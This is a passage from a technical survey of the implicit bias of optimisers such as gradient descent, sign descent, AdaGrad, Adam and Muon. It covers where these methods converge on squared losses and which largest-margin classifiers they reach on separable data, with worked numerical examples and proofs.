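Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) test whether Muon instead finds the solutions with the smallest nuclear norm. Their paper, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, was written almost entirely by an AI system. They report that Muon's end points in matrix sensing do not match these solutions. This is evidence against a preference for low rank, but it does not test the spectral-norm rule, which favours equal singular values. They also note that Muon's update does not come from a Bregman potential, so the mirror descent proof does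 not apply. Their main theorem describes a modified flow that keeps moving among exact fits, where the gradient is zero and Muon without momentum would stop.

These counterexamples show that any general formula for the end point would have to include the step size and could not simply minimise the method's own norm, though they do not rule out such a formula. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, still treat ℓ2 as the only ℓp norm with a Bregman-type rule for linear regression, and study how the other flows move instead of where they end.

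### Coordinate descent and the lasso path

Coordinate descent is closely related to the lasso, a statistical method that minimises the loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖₁. As λ falls to zero, the lasso solutions trace a path to an exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2004 result of Efron and others that compares this path with the path of coordinate descent in infinitely small steps, where tied coordinates share each step. The two paths are identical if every parameter on the lasso path moves in only one direction. If some parameter reverses direction, the paths can differ, and coordinate descent can end at a fit with a larger ℓ1 norm.

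Example 4 shows the agreement. Coordinate descent first raises w₂ to 3.67, then raises w₂ and lowers w₃ together until it reaches (0, 5, −4). No parameter reverses direction, and the end point has the smallest ℓ1 norm of any solution, 9.

Coordinate descent and the lasso path can reach different solutions, as they do for the inputs (2, 1, 0) and (0, ½, ½), both with target 1. Coordinate descent raises w₁ to 0.25, then w₂ to 0.5, then w₃ to 1.5, and ends with an ℓ1 norm of 2.25. The lasso path also begins by raising w₁ to 0.25, but then lowers it back to zero as w₂ grows, and ends at (0, 1, 1), with an ℓ1 norm of 2. Coordinate descent cannot lower w₁ in this way because lowering w₁ on its own would raise the loss.

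### Adaptive methods and the sign vector

AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each entry of the gradient by the square root of a weighted sum of its past squares. Without the small constant ε in the denominator, their first step changes every parameter by the same amount, as sign descent does. After that, the scaling depends on all the gradients so far. For the squared error, Gunasekar and colleagues do not expect any description of AdaGrad's end point to be independent of the step size.

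Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) solved a special case in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y the vector of targets, and s = sign(Xᵀy). If Xs is a multiple of y, then AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all converge from zero to a multiple of s.

The proof starts with the parameters at zero, where the gradient of half the squared error is −Xᵀy. Dividing each entry by its absolute value leaves −s, so the parameters move along s. By the condition on the data, their predictions are then a multiple of y, so the next gradient is again a multiple of Xᵀy and every later step stays on the same line. All gradients are parallel, as they are with a single training example, and the end point again has the smallest possible ℓ∞ norm.

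Wilson and colleagues used this lemma to build a classification problem on which the adaptive methods do badly. The labels are 1 or −1, with 1 somewhat more common, and the model fits them under the squared error. The inputs have these features:

- One feature equals the label.
- Two features always equal 1.
- Each example also has features that equal 1 for it and 0 for every other example. A positive example has one of these, and a negative example has five.

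Only the feature that equals the label helps predict the labels of new examples, but the adaptive methods give every feature that appears in the training set a weight of ¼ or −¼. The label feature and the two constant features all get ¼. A new example has none of the training examples' private features, so its score is (label + 2)/4, which is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one. Both scores are positive, so the model classifies every new example as positive. Its error rate is therefore the share of negative examples, which can be arbitrarily close to half.

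Gradient descent puts most of the weight on the label feature, because its sign matches the label in every example. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, that feature gets a weight of 0.966 and each constant feature gets 0.013. New positive examples score 0.99 and new negative ones score −0.94, so the model classifies all of them correctly.

The construction proves that the choice of optimiser can decide whether a model generalises, even on a convex problem. It does not show that adaptive methods are worse in general, because Wilson and colleagues designed the data so that equal weights would fail. If the correct rule were a multiple of s, the adaptive methods would find it exactly.

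### The 2017 experiments and later tuning

Wilson and colleagues also compared the methods on four neural network tasks. On CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent reached a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The gaps were smaller elsewhere. RMSProp came close to stochastic gradient descent in a character-level model of *War and Peace*. In one parsing task, Adam's best score was 91.11, compared with 91.24. In a second parsing task, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data.

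These experiments tuned the initial step size and its decay but left ε at its default. A large ε dominates the denominator and makes Adam behave much like gradient descent with momentum, so a search that includes ε also covers close approximations of the method that beat Adam in 2017. *A Mirror Descent Perspective of Smoothed Sign Descent* (Wang and Klabjan, 2024) cites several later studies, including Choi et al. (2019), as evidence that tuning ε improves results. The 2017 ranking also has not held generally in practice. Qu and colleagues describe Adam as the dominant optimiser for training large language models.

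### How the stabiliser and gradient noise move the end point

The stabiliser affects the solution even with one training example. Smoothed sign descent divides each gradient entry gᵢ by |gᵢ| + ε, so it acts like sign descent while the gradient is large and like gradient descent once it is small. For the input (1, 2) with target 1 again, using half the squared error as the loss and infinitely small steps from zero, training ends at (0.333, 0.333) for ε = 0, at (0.305, 0.348) for ε = 0.1 and at (0.246, 0.377) for ε = 1. As ε grows further, the end point approaches the gradient descent solution, (0.2, 0.4).

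Wang and Klabjan study the same method on a linear model with weights w = a² − b², where a and b are trained. They prove that the end point approximately meets the conditions for minimising a Bregman-type function related to the ℓ3/2 norm. Within a certain range, a larger ε lowers their bound on the error. The result is narrow because it requires each feature to appear in at most one training example, and the bound covers only two features per example. The bound also does not vanish as ε tends to zero unless the two features have equal size.

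Noise from small batches can make sign descent behave more like gradient descent. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) models this noise as Gaussian, with a variance that is proportional to the loss and the same for every gradient entry. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, each sign is almost random, with a slight bias towards the true sign. This bias is nearly proportional to the gradient: an entry one tenth of the noise's standard deviation gives an average sign of 0.080, and an entry twice as large gives 0.159. The average update therefore points almost along the gradient. In a plain linear model, this approximation leads back to the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

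Jacobs and Burkholz apply the idea to linear models in which each parameter is a product of L trained factors. The averaged flow is a mirror flow with a known potential. For any training inputs, it reaches the exact fit that minimises this potential. When training starts very close to zero, the potential is proportional to the sum of |wᵢ|^(1 + 1/L). The exponent is 3/2 for two factors and approaches 1 as L grows, which favours sparse solutions.

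Of these results, this one comes closest to the rule for mirror descent, but it describes an average under idealised noise, not an individual training run. In an experiment with 20 factors and a target with five nonzero entries, full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss at a dense solution far from the target. Small batches and full batches with added Gaussian noise both recovered the sparse target. Batch size has no effect on where gradient descent ends in a linear model, but here it determined the solution.

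## Classification losses and the largest margin in the optimiser's norm

On exponential-type losses and separable data, steepest descent in any norm reaches the largest margin in that norm, from any starting point and with any small enough steps. On squared-type losses, by contrast, it can miss the exact fit that is smallest in its own norm. Here xₙ is a training input multiplied by its label, 1 or −1, so a positive score ⟨w, xₙ⟩ means a correct classification. The margin of w is its smallest score divided by ‖w‖.

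### How the closest examples take over

For the exponential loss L(w) = Σₙ e^(−⟨w, xₙ⟩), the negative gradient is

−∇L(w) = Σₙ e^(−⟨w, xₙ⟩) · xₙ.

On separable data, the loss can tend to zero only if every score grows without bound, and ‖w‖ with it.

Each example pulls w towards itself with weight e^(−score). When w has length R and direction u, the weights are e^(−R⟨u, xₙ⟩). As R grows, the support vectors, which are the examples closest to the decision boundary and so have the smallest scores, outweigh all others by an exponentially growing factor. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that for almost all separable data sets, the gradient late in training points along a weighted sum of support vectors. Their proof covers any training path on which the loss tends to zero and the direction of w converges.

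Suppose the training inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 2), both with a positive label, and gradient flow starts at zero. At first the two examples have equal weight, so w moves along (1, 1). Throughout training, w = p·(1, 2) + q·(3, 2), where p and q are the accumulated weights of the two examples. The score of (3, 2) exceeds that of (1, 2) by 2p + 6q, so dq/dp = e^(−2p−6q), which gives e^(6q) = 4 − 3e^(−2p). Therefore q stays below (ln 4)/6 ≈ 0.231 however long training lasts, while p grows without limit.

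| Time | Loss | Share of the weight on (1, 2) | w | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 78.5% | (0.65, 0.77) | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 96.1% | (1.60, 2.35) | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 99.4% | (2.53, 4.15) | 1.64 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000000002 | 99.98% | (4.38, 7.83) | 1.79 |

The ratio in the last column tends to 2, since w ends up pointing along (1, 2), but it gets there very slowly.

### Gradient descent and the ℓ2 margin

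Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data behaves as

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm that gives every example a score of at least 1. This is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classification method, and its direction has the largest ℓ2 margin. The result holds for every starting point, every step size below a threshold and every smooth loss with an exponential tail, including the logistic loss. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and never grows faster than ln ln t. In the example, ŵ is (0.2, 0.4) and ρ(t) tends to (0.692, 0.459).

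The support vectors explain why ŵ appears. Late gradients are weighted sums of support vectors, and they eventually outweigh everything that came before. The limit direction is therefore also such a sum. Rescale it so that the support vectors have a score of exactly 1, and call the result ŵ = Σₙ αₙxₙ, with no αₙ negative. If v is any other vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, then

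⟨ŵ, v⟩ = Σₙ αₙ⟨xₙ, v⟩ ≥ Σₙ αₙ = ‖ŵ‖²,

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality v is at least as long as ŵ.

Many classifiers add an intercept b to the score, which amounts to giving every input an extra feature equal to 1. Gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone, so the two can return different boundaries.

### A slow approach

The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all data sets the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. The starting point can therefore affect the direction for a very long time, even though it has no effect on the limit. If gradient flow in the example starts at (8, −4), it reaches (12, 4) only at about time 97 million, and its direction is then still 45 degrees away from the limit.

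Soudry and colleagues recommend using the validation error rate instead of the validation loss to decide when to stop training, because the loss can rise while the classifier is still improving. If the limiting classifier gets even one validation example wrong, that example's score becomes ever more negative as w grows, and the validation loss rises like ln t. In their CIFAR-10 image classifier, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 between epochs 400 and 4,000, while the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%.

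The result depends on how quickly the loss decays. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent still reaches the largest ℓ2 margin for a large family of losses that decay faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. For instance, under a loss that decays like 1/score, an example with twice the score of another always has a quarter of its weight in the gradient, however large both scores become, so examples far from the boundary keep affecting the solution.

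Among the losses studied, those with exponential tails give the best convergence rate for a fixed step size, but that rate is only 1/ln t. The steps shrink with the gradient, so w grows very slowly. Dividing each gradient by its size prevents this shrinkage. Nacson and colleagues prove that, for the exponential loss, such normalisation improves the rate to ln t/√t.

### Steepest descent in any norm

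Theorem 5 of Gunasekar and colleagues extends the result from the ℓ2 norm to all norms. For steepest descent on the exponential loss with separable data, the margin of w(t) tends to the largest possible value,

γ = max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of minₙ ⟨w, xₙ⟩.

If only one unit vector attains γ, then w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to it from any starting point. The step size must stay below both a fixed bound η₊ and 1/(B²L(w)), where B is the largest dual norm of any input. The preprint's statement of the theorem has the "max" of these two bounds as the limit, but it should be the "min", because the proof uses both. As the loss falls, 1/(B²L(w)) grows, so eventually only η₊ limits the step size.

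The inputs that served as a counterexample for squared-type losses, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0), cause no trouble here. If their labels are 1 and −1, the theorem gives a different limit for each method:

| Method | Norm | Limit of w/‖w‖ | Margin in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (0, −0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 |
| Steepest descent in ℓ4/3 | ℓ4/3 | (0.003, −0.287, 0.854) | 0.570 |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (0.218, −0.436, 0.873) | 0.655 |
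| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 1 |

All four classify both training examples correctly but can disagree on new ones. For the input (3, 1, 0), the classifiers from coordinate descent and ℓ4/3 steepest descent give a negative score, and the other two give a positive one.

For matrix parameters and the spectral norm, the theorem describes an idealised Muon without momentum. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that Muon with a fixed stabiliser and a fixed number of iterations reaches the largest Frobenius margin instead.

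### The proof

The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast w grows. Let u be a vector of length one with margin γ. Then

⟨−∇L(w), u⟩ = Σₙ e^(−⟨w, xₙ⟩)⟨xₙ, u⟩ ≥ γL(w).

Since u has length one, the dual norm of the gradient is at least as large, so ‖∇L(w)‖* ≥ γL(w) at every w.

With infinitely small steps, steepest descent lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇L‖*², while ‖w‖ grows at most at the rate ‖∇L‖*. Therefore −ln L grows at the rate ‖∇L‖*²/L, which is at least γ‖∇L‖*. So −ln L increases by at least γ for each unit of distance w travels.

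The smallest score is at least −ln L, because the loss includes the term e^(−smallest score). After the weights have travelled a distance S, the smallest score is at least γS − ln L(w₀), and ‖w‖ is at most S + ‖w₀‖. The margin is the smallest score divided by ‖w‖, so these bounds give a lower bound on the margin that tends to γ as S grows without bound. No vector has a margin above γ, so the margin also tends to γ.

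Finite steps add an error proportional to Σ η²‖∇L‖*². The step-size condition ensures that each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖*². Since the loss can fall by no more than its starting value, the total error is finite, and it tends to zero when divided by ‖w‖.

On a squared-type loss, training covers a finite distance, so every early step still affects the final solution. That solution minimises a norm only if all the steps together satisfy an exact condition, and for most norms they do not. On an exponential-type loss, ‖w‖ grows without bound, so the fixed contribution from the starting point and any finite stretch of training becomes negligible by comparison. However, the theorem describes only the limit, and the early steps may still dominate when training stops.

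### AdaBoost as coordinate descent

Researchers already knew the ℓ1 case of Theorem 5 from AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, called weak learners, into a weighted vote. If each feature of an input is the output of one weak learner, the parameters are the voting weights, and AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. In each round, it gives every training example the weight e^(−score) and changes the voting weight of the weak learner that does best on the weighted examples.

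Researchers were at first puzzled by how well AdaBoost predicted on new data, and later explained it by implicit ℓ1 regularisation. Gunasekar and colleagues credit several later papers, including Telgarsky (2013), with proving that AdaBoost with small enough steps reaches the largest ℓ1 margin. Their own proof follows Telgarsky's strategy, but they had to generalise the inequality between the gradient and the loss.

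The limit on the step size is necessary. A common variant uses exact line search, which sets the chosen parameter to the value that minimises the loss. The gradient shrinks during training, but these moves may not, so the implied step size η can grow without bound. Rudin and others showed in 2004 that the method can then converge to a direction that does not have the largest ℓ1 margin.

### Mirror descent on separable data

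Mirror descent is a natural candidate for the same kind of result, because its potential determines which solution it reaches on squared-type losses. Sun and colleagues prove such a result for homogeneous potentials, where multiplying w by c multiplies ψ(w) by a fixed power of c. For example, with the potential Σᵢ |wᵢ|^p and p above 1, mirror descent reaches the largest ℓp margin from any starting point. The paper describes mirror descent as the first method known to have a bias independent of the step size in general geometries for both squared-type and classification losses. With a fixed step size, the error after t steps shrinks like a power of 1/ln t. Under further assumptions on the potential, a normalised variant improves this to a power of 1/t.

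Other potentials change shape as w grows. In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024) show that only the shape far from the origin affects the direction mirror flow converges to. They take the sets on which ψ(w) ≤ c, shrink each to a fixed size and let c grow. If the shrunken sets converge to a shape with the origin in its interior, that shape is the unit ball of what they call the horizon function, a norm that may give w and −w different values. Mirror flow then converges to the direction with the largest margin in this norm, if that direction is unique.

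The potential Σᵢ (cosh wᵢ − 1) grows exponentially in each entry. At w = (10, 5), the second entry accounts for less than 1% of the total, and its share shrinks further as w grows. Only the largest entry counts in the limit, so the horizon function is the ℓ∞ norm. The hyperbolic entropy, Σᵢ (wᵢ arcsinh wᵢ − √(wᵢ² + 1)), grows only slightly faster than Σᵢ |wᵢ|, and its horizon function is the ℓ1 norm. The hyperbolic entropy also describes some models with factorised parameters.

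The proof resembles the one for gradient descent, but it works in the dual variables. The vector ∇ψ(w) adds up the loss gradients, so its direction tends to that of a weighted sum of support vectors. The horizon function then maps this direction back to a direction for w.

Pesme and colleagues require a potential that is defined for all parameter vectors and whose gradient grows without bound. The entropy potential does not meet this requirement because it is restricted to positive parameters. It still leads to the largest ℓ1 margin in the simplest case, where the single input is (1, 2) and training starts at (1, 1). The parameters stay on the curve w₂ = w₁², so their direction tends to (0, 1), which maximises the ℓ1 margin. Convergence to the largest margin is not guaranteed in general. For some potentials that arise from products of three or more factors, the horizon function is the ℓ1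 norm, but training can converge to a direction without the largest ℓ1 margin.

The theorem gives no convergence rate. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that two potentials with the same horizon function lead to the same largest-margin solution, but reaching it may take exponentially longer with one than with the other.

### AdaGrad keeps its early history

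AdaGrad divides the gradient entry gᵢ by √Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the sum of that entry's squares so far. Theorem 6 of Gunasekar and colleagues shows that every Gᵢ stays finite on separable data with the exponential loss and a small enough step size η. Each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2) Σᵢ gᵢ²/√Gᵢ. The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so these terms have a finite sum over training, and that sum is at least as large as the final √Gᵢ. Early gradients therefore continue to affect the scaling, whereas late gradients would determine it if Gᵢ grew without bound. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that the starting point and the step size permanently influence the limit direction.

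Qian and Qian (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data*, identify that direction. They prove that with a small enough constant step size, it always exists and is the direction of the vector that minimises

Σᵢ √Gᵢ · wᵢ²

among all vectors that give every example a score of at least 1. Here Gᵢ is the final value of the sum, including a small constant ε. AdaGrad thus also maximises a margin, but in a norm that depends on the gradients it met during training.

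If the only input is (1, 2), every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so the method minimises w₁² + 2w₂² and converges to the direction (1, 1), as sign descent does. Qian and Qian show that with ε = 0, any single input with two positive entries leads to this direction. The solution is sensitive to small changes in the data. Changing the input from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) turns the solution by 90 degrees, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1).

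On some data sets, the scaling has no effect. With the inputs (−1, 2) and (2, −1), any w that gives both examples a score of at least 1 has w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1. The vector (1, 1) therefore has the smallest weighted norm for any choice of positive weights, so AdaGrad and gradient descent agree. Qian and Qian prove that the two agree with positive probability on random data with at least as many examples as parameters.

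Their paper leaves open whether different starting points or step sizes change the limit. A finite Gᵢ makes this possible but does not prove it. The inputs (1, 2) and (3, 2) from above show that the starting point can change the limit. Only (1, 2) is a support vector, and minimising the weighted sum gives w₂/w₁ = 2√(G₁/G₂). If training starts at (5, −5), it misclassifies (1, 2), whose gradients dominate both sums, and w ends up along (1, 1). If it starts at (−5, 5), it misclassifies (3, 2), and w ends up along about (1, 3).

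The limit of w₂/w₁ also depends on the step size. Starting from zero, the limit is about 1.65 with infinitely small steps. With a step size of 1, the first gradient, (4, 4), makes up nearly all of both sums, and the limit is about 1.99. For gradient descent, the limit is 2 in all of these cases.

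## Adam and Muon on classification: how implementation details change the answer

Adam resembles sign descent and Muon resembles steepest descent in the spectral norm, so Theorem 5 suggests that Adam reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin and Muon the largest spectral-norm margin. Researchers have proved both results for idealised versions of the methods. In practice, both methods add a stabiliser and use mini-batches, and Muon also approximates a matrix operation. Each of these details can change which classifier training converges to.

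### The Adam update

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. With gradient gₜ at step t, it computes, entry by entry,

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ,

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ · mₜ/(√vₜ + ε).

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If the gradient hardly changes over the steps the averages cover, mₜ is close to gₜ and √vₜ is close to |gₜ|, so each parameter moves by about ηₜ in the direction opposite to its gradient. With β₁ = β₂ = ε = 0, the method is exactly sign descent.

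Unlike AdaGrad's sums, these averages give older gradients less weight. At β₂ = 0.99, a squared gradient from 1,000 steps ago has 0.00004 times the weight of the latest one.

### Adam without a stabiliser

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that Adam with ε = 0 reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin on separable data under exponential or logistic loss. They assume full-batch gradients, β₁ ≤ β₂, and a starting point where no gradient entry is zero. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum diverges.

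On the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 2), both labelled positive, Adam without a stabiliser therefore converges to the direction (1, 1) from any starting point, whereas gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 2).

The proof compares Adam with sign descent. As the step sizes shrink, the gradient changes less and less over the stretch of training that the averages cover, so Adam's ratio approaches a sign. The ratio can still be far from a sign in entries where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues handle these entries by showing that the errors in both averages are bounded by a quantity that shrinks along with the loss.

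With step sizes proportional to t^(−2/3), the gap to the largest margin shrinks at least as fast as ln t/t^(1/3). This is much faster than plain gradient descent's logarithmic rate, but normalised gradient descent also has a polynomial rate.

With several classes, the parameters form a matrix with one row per class, and the margin is the smallest amount by which a correct class's score exceeds any other class's score. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that Adam without a stabiliser reaches the largest margin in the max-norm (the largest absolute value of any entry in the matrix). The paper's bound on the convergence rate does not depend on the number of classes.

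### A fixed stabiliser leads back to the ℓ2 margin

On separable data the gradients tend to zero, so any fixed positive ε eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and step size η/ε. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 by Bohan Wang and others proving that Adam with a fixed positive ε therefore reaches the largest ℓ2 margin.

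The limit thus depends on whether ε is exactly zero, but real training stops after finitely many steps. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 50 random examples and 50 features, Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ was still approaching the ℓ∞ solution after a million steps. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with five classes and 25 features, Adam first approached the largest max-norm margin, then began to turn towards the ℓ2 solution after about 10,000 steps. The turn came earlier for larger ε.

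The number of steps differs so much between the two experiments because the turning point depends on when the gradients reach ε, which the number of steps alone does not determine. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, studied this for smoothed sign descent, which is Adam without the running averages. While the method still acts like sign descent, the smallest score grows by about γ∞, the largest ℓ∞ margin, for each unit of total step size, so the gradients should reach ε once the step sizes add up to about ln(1/ε)/γ∞. In simulations with ε between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹², the fitted slopes were within 2% of this prediction on average, but nobody has proved the formula.

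Smoothed sign descent reaches the turning point quickly compared with what follows. Suppose the only input is (1, 2), so γ∞ = 3. Suppose also that the method starts from zero with the exponential loss, ε = 10⁻⁸ and infinitely small steps. The formula then gives a turning point at a total step size of 6.1.

| Total step size | Largest gradient entry | w | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | (5.85, 5.92) | 1.01 |
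| 100 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | (7.39, 8.58) | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | (8.33, 10.46) | 1.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | (9.25, 12.30) | 1.33 |
| 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | (12.01, 17.82) | 1.48 |

The ratio tends to 2, the gradient descent solution. But at a step size of 0.001, the method takes about 6,000 steps to reach the turning point and a billion to reach a ratio of 1.33. So although the ℓ2 result gives the correct limit, the ℓ∞ result describes this example better at any realistic length of training.

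The position of ε in the formula also matters. Some papers use √(vₜ + ε) instead of √vₜ + ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the square root, ε dominates the denominator once gradients fall below 10⁻⁴, rather than 10⁻⁸, which can happen much earlier in training.

### A stabiliser that shrinks during training

Wang and colleagues also let ε shrink as training goes on and obtained a whole family of solutions between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ones. They set εₜ = ε₀e^(−κS), where S is the total step size so far and κ is a chosen rate between 0 and γ∞. For smoothed sign descent on the exponential loss, with step sizes that have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, they prove that w/S converges to the vector u that minimises

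Σⱼ (−|uⱼ| − ln(1 − |uⱼ|))

among all vectors that give every example a score of at least κ.

The rate κ sets how fast the smallest score grows. If that score grew faster than κS, the gradients would fall below the stabiliser εₜ and the steps would become small. If it grew more slowly, the gradients would stay well above εₜ and the method would take full sign steps, which raise the score faster than κS. The two effects balance when the gradients shrink at the same rate as εₜ.

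For small κ, u is short and the function above is close to half the squared ℓ2 length of u, so the direction of u approaches the ℓ2 solution. As κ approaches γ∞, only vectors near the ℓ∞ solution can satisfy the constraint. For the single input (1, 2), the ratio u₂/u₁ is 1.88 at κ = 0.3, 1.44 at κ = 1.5 and 1.08 at κ = 2.7.

The proof rewrites training as a form of mirror descent. It gives each example a weight proportional to e^(κS − score). Each training step multiplies these weights by exponential factors, as in exponentiated gradient descent.

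The result does not carry over to Adam in the experiments. At the end of training, the average distance between w/S and the predicted vector was 0.09 for smoothed sign descent and 0.84 for both Adam and RMSProp. The runs were limited in length and covered only some schedules, so they do not rule out a similar result for Adam under other conditions.

### One example per step

Stochastic gradient descent reaches the largest ℓ2 margin at any batch size, but Adam's solution can depend on the batch size even when ε = 0. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, analyse Adam when it processes one example per step in a fixed cyclic order. For β₂ close to 1, the movement over one pass through the data is approximately proportional to

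−Σᵢ∇Lᵢ / √(Σᵢ(∇Lᵢ)²)

in each entry, where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient from example i. With full batches, the denominator would be |Σᵢ∇Lᵢ|, and the ratio would be a sign.

Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and −0.9 for one parameter, and 1 and 0.9 for another. Full-batch Adam moves both parameters by the same amount, because both sums are positive. Per-sample Adam moves them in the ratio 0.1 to 1.9, as gradient descent does, because Adam's denominator is the same for both parameters.

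Baek and colleagues prove this observation for data in which, within each example, all entries have the same absolute value. The denominators are then the same for every parameter, so Adam no longer rescales parameters relative to each other. If the loss tends to zero and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, per-sample Adam reaches the largest ℓ2 margin.

Their experiment used the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with a positive label. The ℓ2 solution points along (19, 13, 11, 5), which has an ℓ∞ margin of 2.53. The largest possible ℓ∞ margin is 3, which (1, 1, 1, 0) attains. Adam with a batch size of 1 converged to the ℓ2 solution, while full-batch Adam reached the largest ℓ∞ margin.

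On general data, the limit can differ from both of these solutions. Baek and colleagues show that, for the approximate update above, the limit has the largest margin in a norm that depends on the data, assuming that the directions of the parameters and the updates converge. On ten random points with 50 features, per-sample Adam converged to a direction closer to the ℓ2 solution than full-batch Adam did.

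Signum (sign descent with momentum) remains biased towards the maximum ℓ∞-margin solution at any batch size if the momentum parameter is close enough to 1. It averages the gradients before taking the sign. An average over many passes is close to the full-batch gradient, so its sign is usually the same. Adam instead squares each single-example gradient before averaging, so √vₜ does not approach the size of the full-batch gradient even when averaged over many passes.

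Signum needs the momentum. On the same four inputs, sign descent with one example per step and no momentum moves w along the sign pattern of the current input, however well the model already classifies it. One pass with a fixed step size adds a multiple of (2, 1, 1, −1) to w, and this direction has an ℓ∞ margin of 1.5, half the largest possible. The margin result for steepest descent can therefore fail with mini-batches. Li, Tang and Zou study the effects of sampling and variance reduction more generally in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*.

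### The Muon update

Ideal Muon without momentum replaces the gradient matrix G = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, its polar factor, whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. The polar factor of the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3, for example, is the identity matrix. Computing a singular value decomposition at every step is expensive for large matrices, so the practical algorithm approximates the polar factor using only matrix multiplications. With its default settings, each step works as follows:

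1. Update the running average of the gradients: Mₜ = 0.95·Mₜ₋₁ + 0.05·Gₜ.
2. Mix in the current gradient again, a form of Nesterov momentum: Nₜ = 0.95·Mₜ + 0.05·Gₜ.
3. Scale the result to a Frobenius norm below one: X = Nₜ/(‖Nₜ‖_F + ε), with ε = 10⁻⁷.
4. Replace X by 3.4445·X − 4.7750·XXᵀX + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times.
5. Subtract ηX from the parameter matrix W.

The fourth step is a Newton–Schulz iteration. It leaves the singular vectors unchanged and maps each singular value s to

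p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

This quintic polynomial multiplies small singular values by about 3.44 per iteration, but they do not converge to 1. Once they are large enough, they keep moving between 0.5 and 1.25. The cubic polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³ increases small singular values more slowly, but its iterates converge to 1 from any starting value between 0 and 1.

### Muon with an exact polar factor

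In the final version of *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) prove that Muon with an exact polar factor reaches the largest spectral-norm margin on separable data. The result covers momentum and cross-entropy, the standard loss for multiclass classification.

Theorem 5 covers only the exponential loss and two classes, so the multiclass proof needs a substitute for its inequality between gradient and loss. In the paper's earlier version, Fan and colleagues use the average probability the model gives to wrong classes. The entrywise ℓ1 norm of the gradient is at least γ times this average, where γ is the largest max-norm margin, and the ratio of the average to the loss approaches 1 as both tend to zero. The same argument works for the spectral norm with the matching dual norm and margin. With step sizes proportional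 to 1/√t, the margin gap of steepest descent without momentum shrinks like ln t/√t.

### Practical Muon becomes gradient descent

Wu and colleagues prove that practical Muon reaches the largest Frobenius margin. Their theorem holds for any fixed number K of Newton–Schulz iterations, any fixed ε above zero, and a general class of polynomials that includes the quintic and the cubic.

This is because the update becomes linear in the gradient G once G is far below ε. The scaling step then divides by almost exactly ε, so X is close to G/ε and all its singular values are tiny. For tiny s, the quintic approximately multiplies s by 3.4445, so five iterations multiply it by about 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485. The update is therefore about 485·G/ε, with an error proportional to ‖G‖². Its singular values are now proportional to those of the gradient instead of equal.

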